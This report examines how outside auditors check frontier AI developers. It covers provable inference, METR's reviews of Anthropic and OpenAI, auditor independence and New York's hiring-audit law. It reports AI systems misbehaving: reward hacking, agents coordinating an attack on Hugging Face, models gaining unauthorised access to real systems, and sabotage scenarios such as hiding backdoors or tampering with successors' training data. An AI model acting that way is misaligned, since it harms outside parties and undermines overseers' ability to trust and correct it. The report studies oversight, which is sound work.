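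A third method attaches a mathematical proof to the model's reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside researchers. "Inference" here means running a trained model to produce a reply. FlashProve works in three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
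2. After the model has replied, the provider runs a program that produces a proof that the committed weights generated that reply.
3. The user or auditor checks the proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds, without seeing the weights.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that shows a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Proofs of this general kind start from an exchange in which a checker asks random questions about the calculation, and a cheat would almost certainly get at least one wrong. A hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable string, then generates the questions instead of the checker. The proof therefore depends on the hash function being secure, but not on the provider or the chip maker being honest.

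Earlier proof systems were too slow for most purposes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. It is this fast partly because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, and the work of proving grows with that smaller number.

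Proving a reply still takes about 72 times the normal chip time, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Few companies would accept that for every reply, but an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample. At the reported speeds, one chip could prove 300 full-length requests in about 47 minutes, and the auditor could check them one after another in about an hour and a half. If all 300 proofs were valid, the auditor could apply the rule of three again and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the replies came from another model. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the replies had gone out. Otherwise, the provider could use the right model only for the requests it expected to prove.

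There are other limits. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, while the institute's cyber tests allowed agents up to 100 million. The software could also contain mistakes. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the method's main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked version and the running code match. Someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

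Methods that need less computation than a full zero-knowledge proof give weaker guarantees. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text. Other providers can check these with a fraction of the original computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof it was compared with but does not give identical guarantees. These methods may be enough to catch a reseller cutting costs, but an auditor who expects deliberate deception has more reason to use the full proof.

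### Which model ran, and whether it is safe

FlashProve could show whether customers are using the model that the auditor examined, which audits at AAL-2 and above have to establish. It can't show that the model is safe, because the proof would be just as valid if the committed model gave dangerous advice or contained a hidden backdoor. In the benefits office, proofs for all 10,000 claims would show that the city used the right model, but the model would still mishandle people with two employers.

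A fingerprint also can't show whether a change matters. A harmless correction and the removal of all safety training would each produce a new fingerprint, and the auditor would have to run tests to tell them apart. The proofs cover only the replies for which someone requests them, so they can't reveal an undisclosed model that only the company's own staff use.

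## What have outside reviews of the leading AI developers found, and on what terms?

Outsiders can study the models a company keeps for its own staff only if the company gives them access. METR, the evaluator that lowered its estimate for GPT-5.4 after finding reward hacking, has done several such reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI since 2025. The terms have varied widely, and they affect how much a reader can conclude from the results.

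METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But the companies give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research, so the lack of a fee doesn't by itself show that METR is independent.

| Review | Question | Time and access | Company's power over the text | Conclusion |
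|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Is the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Several rounds of drafts; internal documents and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR judged the redactions | The risk is low |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | How and why did agents attack Hugging Face? | Six days on site; over 1,000 full transcripts | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the scope and terms | Preliminary answers to seven questions |
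| Anthropic, October 2026 | Is the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions low? | A "relatively lightweight" review of one internal report | Anthropic could redact or veto, and did neither | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Eleven weeks; internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence | Models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI |

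### Two reviews of Anthropic's own argument

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It defined sabotage as a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including a model hiding backdoors in code or tampering with its successors' training data. It argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long tasks to carry out such sabotage, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

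*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR tested Anthropic's argument against evidence the public couldn't see. METR read the full report, a critique by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests, and interviewed key employees. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, then followed up on matters such as the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

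METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning that would reveal them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. Anthropic then fixed many of them, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor problems.

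Anthropic also let METR compare the full report with the public one and comment on what was missing. The redactions were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR considered them justified, but found that two of them mattered to its conclusions. One hid an estimate of how much Anthropic had scaled up computing for Opus 4, and the other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. Readers couldn't check the estimate, but they knew what it was about and that METR had seen it.

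In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed after Anthropic responded.

The October 2026 review asked much the same question as the one a year earlier, about much more capable models, but METR had less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the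 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic in both years, but the second agreement is much weaker support for the company's safety work. If the risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, that conclusion could be wrong for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

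Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says that it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, given how critical the review is. But a veto right makes published reviews weaker evidence, because readers can't tell whether a company has blocked a more critical one.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked there for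 six days in total, without pay.

OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. Its staff answered questions and collected data on request while OpenAI's own investigation continued. The researchers could therefore study the evidence early, but OpenAI's understanding of the incident kept changing as they worked. They described their answers to the seven agreed questions as preliminary.

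The agreed dates ran from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how well OpenAI investigated, or what it planned to fix. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents today would probably want to know about those fixes first.

OpenAI also wrote its own report. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication and did not check its claims. The report draws partly on the outside inquiry, so agreement between the two may be weaker evidence than it looks.

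The two sides agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Where it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the researchers also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. Corrections from people who know the facts are useful, but readers can't see how the emphasis changed.

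### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work is too commercially sensitive, or too useful to malicious actors, to publish, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators instead. The company wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

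EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and office space. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

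An evaluator who works in the office can notice things that nobody thought to put in a document request, whereas in a review based on one report, the company has already decided what is relevant. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place resident inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's position, since a bank can't remove its inspectors, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and not because the law requires it.

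Anthropic has given up its veto over what the team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal their content. These terms are a clear improvement on those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. METR published that review five days after the announcement but had agreed to it earlier.

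Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. An observer with an Anthropic laptop may see a great deal and still misjudge it, and other researchers can correct the mistake only if they can repeat some of the work.

### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

On 5 November METR published its most ambitious review of Anthropic so far, on whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. This matters because AI that helps build its own successors could leave people less and less time to notice and correct problems.

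According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes another exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

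Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't surprise them.

Part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analyst's choices, such as which models to include or what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

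When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate means that without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of twice the old rate.

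In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Both figures could be roughly right, because an experiment that takes an hour to write instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run, and may still fail.

METR also found that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but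 it gave readers a different impression from the one Anthropic's own staff had.

That difference matters because Anthropic uses the speed of its research to judge risk. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

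### What a reader can and can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

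METR's conclusion fits the numbers it did publish, since a central estimate of about two is well within the ranges. But the range is too wide to treat "twice as fast" as a measurement. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know something about what is missing.

Readers can't examine the redacted evidence or decide whether they would have weighed it as METR did. This matters most for the 80 per cent figure, which is a subjective estimate. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Brinsa reports that METR said readers must trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

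On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

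Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if the hidden evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. METR accepted a similar commercial justification in 2025, but those redactions were small. This time the company under review decided alone how to balance secrecy against scrutiny, and even a parliamentary committee couldn't get around its decision. Anthropic could still let a second evaluator see the evidence in confidence. If that evaluator also arrived at about 80 per cent, the public would have much better reason to believe the figure.

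### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra was one of the METR staff members who investigated OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports a role for outside evaluators but worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. An auditor needs claims that evidence can confirm or refute, and Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standard claims of that kind about safety.

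There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. An auditor without a standard or a reliable test must rely on personal judgement. Cotra thinks a field can't develop safety standards from judgements whose basis nobody else can see, so she wants the evidence itself to be public.

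Cotra's first point seems right for some of the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR reviewed. Its section on misalignment is structured, with eight numbered claims, two of them divided further. But one claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is that "threat modeling is sufficient". An auditor of the benefits office could compare 500 flagged files with payslips and count the discrepancies. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for misalignment that is by definition unknown. Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore think the report far from adequate and still agree that the risk was probably low. Another careful reader might have disagreed, and no accepted criterion would have settled the matter.

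Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

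Anthropic discovered this before METR had examined the transcripts, so having to hand records to an outsider was apparently enough to expose a gap in the company's own search. Even without a theory of how models come to have bad goals, auditors can already determine whether a search covered all the relevant records. They can also compare a company's public statements with its private ones, as METR did with the "factor of 2".

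Waiting would also have drawbacks. METR and the companies worked out much of their current practice by trying it. In 2025 METR worked from documents and interviews that Anthropic supplied. A year later it had staff inside the company, using much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It is hard to see how anyone could have written good rules for this in advance.

Starting early creates a risk that readers will mistake an expert's best guess for a verified fact. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting the two separately. For instance, an auditor could confirm that a company's incident records are complete, then present the view that catastrophe is unlikely as an opinion, with reasons. The wording of METR's reviews already comes close to this.

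Cotra's demand for public evidence is harder to meet. For standards to develop from these early reviews, other evaluators must be able to study how METR reached its judgements, including those they disagree with. Anyone who tries to do that with the 80 per cent estimate will face the same redactions as the House of Commons did.

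## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays or admits it?

Readers who can't see the evidence behind a review have to trust the reviewer's judgement. How much they should trust it depends partly on what the reviewer could lose by displeasing the company, whether that is a fee or something else.

### Money, access and people

Suppose the developer in the invented audit pays its auditor $500,000 regardless of the findings. That fee alone gives the auditor little reason to be lenient. The hope of another contract next year is a stronger reason, because the developer can hire someone else. Even an unpaid auditor needs permission to see internal records, and the developer can refuse that permission next time.

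An AI company can also support an auditor with free computing. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators spent the credits on a model from the model family involved in the attack, so they also relied on OpenAI's technology to study OpenAI's agents.

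An auditor who owns shares in the company loses money if a critical report lowers the share price. A conflict of interest can also arise when a competitor owns shares in the auditor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

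An evaluator may also have personal ties to the company, such as a past job there, hopes of a future one, or friends or a spouse on its staff. Bak-Coleman's post criticises AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The employment question on AEF-1's checklist covers only people who work for the company "simultaneously", which leaves out recent jobs and pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct answer on the checklist was still "No" because the standard did not treat the talks as employment. METR did disclose the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures.

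### The Gujarat experiment

Strong evidence about how auditors respond to such incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Despite these rules, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common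 kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
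- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked plants in both groups without warning the auditors who worked under the old system. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for one pollutant, particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. The researchers found that 41 per cent were. The auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously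 clean. The researchers found only 19 per cent there.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

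About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The new system did not end false reporting. The researchers introduced all its parts together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without back-checks would do little to stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and back-checks without random assignment would still let auditors win business with a reputation for leniency.

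### What carries over to AI

Other industries could copy the payment pool fairly directly. In AI, a fund could collect a charge from every frontier developer and pay auditors a fixed rate. A second team could also back-check the first auditor's work by repeating a random fifth of its tests. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model for the second team.

Gujarat's way of measuring auditors' accuracy is harder to copy in AI auditing. The auditors and engineering colleges in Gujarat used the same instruments and compared their readings with a numerical limit. A second AI auditor can check whether the first copied the test logs correctly and reported every failure. But there is no settled test for dangerous hidden aims, so paying auditors for "accuracy" in finding them would reward guessing what the second auditor will think.

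Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Few organisations can examine a frontier AI developer in depth, and choosing randomly among three of them doesn't help much if all three have staff who used to work for that developer.

The Gujarat regulator also had the power to penalise plants. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants in the study had their utilities cut off at least once. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour because the plants expected the regulator to act on the findings. An honest report about an AI developer will change the developer's behaviour only if a regulator, customer or insurer is ready to act on it.

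### Who audits the auditors?

Financial auditing in the United States uses a different remedy. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a separate private non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervises those auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the board after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. According to Duflo and colleagues, the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines.

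The Act also requires the board to inspect audit firms' past work, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, approves the board's rules. Compulsory charges, mostly on listed companies, fund the board, so its inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of the firms they inspect.

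The Act provides something like the Gujarat system's back-checks, but not its random assignment or central payment of auditors. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues propose an inspecting body for AI modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit, and the government would have the final say over its standards. They aim to combine public authority with the speed of a private organisation.

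A body that inspects AI auditors would need legal power to see confidential files. If Anthropic could withhold the material it removed from METR's November report, inspectors could check whether METR had followed its procedures but not whether the evidence supported its conclusions. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which the new body might oversee. These staff know the work well, but they have an interest in standards that their own organisations can meet.

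### Other remedies

Each of the main proposals weakens some ties and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The link between one company's fee and one auditor's report | The company's power to refuse access |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and the hope of repeat business | A shortage of qualified auditors |
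| Cooling-off periods | The pull of a past or future job | Friendships and shared beliefs |
| Accreditation | The market for incompetent or dishonest auditors | Poor work that the accrediting body doesn't check |
| Legal protection for research | Fear of a lawsuit or a closed account | Lack of access to internal records |

A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it. Brundage and colleagues want such gaps in both directions, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. These gaps leave fewer experts to choose from, since many people who understand how a frontier developer works learned it at one. A compromise is to let an expert with a conflict of interest advise but not decide. Bak-Coleman cites American heart-disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote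 on the affected recommendations.

California may be the first place to accredit AI auditors. In August 2026 its legislature passed SB 813, a bill that would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations for frontier models by January 2028. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certificate and separate endorsements for specialities, because an expert in computer security may know little about biological weapons.

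Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, helps researchers the company didn't invite. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards may have broken the terms of service, and the developer could close their account or sue. A safe harbour protects researchers from both if they act in good faith and follow agreed practices. Brundage and colleagues would make the protection conditional, so that careless auditors remain liable for harm. A safe harbour is the only remedy in the table that doesn't need the developer's cooperation for each study, but it gives researchers no right to see internal models or records.

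### The dispute over METR

METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers as well as money from the companies themselves. It accepts other donations and has a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. It also uses free tokens from AI companies, which it describes as "significant". Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

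In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators such as METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was not independent and was far too small, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

Gyges supports the first charge with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The free tokens are also worth a great deal of money, even if METR would never resell them.

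Gyges also argues that METR's funding connects it to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR from the start but admits to having no proof. The funding connection is real but indirect, and it is weaker evidence than the social ties, which METR itself reports.

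*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has financed much of AI safety research. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces how the same wealthy donors invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to such an arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

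METR's published work is the best evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate and disclosed that the company had removed most of the key evidence from another review. An organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would have written something milder. But the stakes were modest, because METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw its most profitable model.

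Gyges's point about size is hard to dispute. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and METR has told the press that it has about 35. A small team can investigate a well-chosen question, as METR has shown, but it can't monitor the whole company. METR has not always claimed the role that others give it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

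Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down every potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but its weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be cheap compared with the assessments.

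### Is refusing fees enough?

Because METR refuses fees, it doesn't have to worry that a harsh report will leave it unable to pay salaries, as a commercial auditor with one large client might. But its assessments depend on access, which is harder to replace than money. If one foundation stops giving, METR can ask another, but only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons for leniency as an auditor who wants to be rehired. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this pressure, and it is hard to see how any disclosure form could, since every evaluator who works by invitation would have to give the same answer.

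In the Gujarat experiment, central payment and random assignment made auditors more honest but did not make plants more willing to submit audits. About 70 per cent of plants in the new system submitted audits each year, much the same as in the old one, although the law allowed the regulator to close plants that failed to submit. Frontier developers that are reviewed only voluntarily have even less reason to admit an auditor they expect to be critical.

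A contract can reduce the problem. The developer could promise three years of access, ending it early only for a serious security breach, and the evaluator could keep the right to announce any refusal. Anthropic has already given up its veto over what the embedded METR team publishes. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can keep that pledge and still replace an evaluator it dislikes with a more agreeable one.

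The law could require companies to admit auditors chosen by someone else. An auditor admitted this way and paid a fixed fee from a common pool would probably be more independent than an unpaid auditor who needs the company's permission to enter.

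## What do audit laws require, and have they worked?

A law can force an unwilling company to accept an auditor, but it also has to define which companies it covers, what the auditor checks and what happens after a bad result. New York City's law, which covers hiring software, has the longest record. In July 2023 it became the first in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms.

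### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and the required notices. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law doesn't require comparisons by age or disability.

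The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men, the selection rates are 30 and 40 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.75 for women and 1 for men. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone.

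American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different regulator enforces them.

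The city's theory was that publishing the figures would let applicants avoid employers with bad results and lead employers to demand fairer software. That can only happen if employers publish the figures and applicants find them.

### What employers published

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers, about 5 per cent, had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

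Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same product, and only one of them might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have done the audit and kept it private on legal advice. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which the absence of a posted audit is not evidence of a violation.

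Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year costs at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

This probably explains why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues note that the 13 different audit reports in the earlier study contained 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of them above 0.8. Employers with worse figures could have stopped using the tool, decided that the law didn't cover them, or not published their results, so the 96 per cent figure can't show that hiring software in New York is fair.

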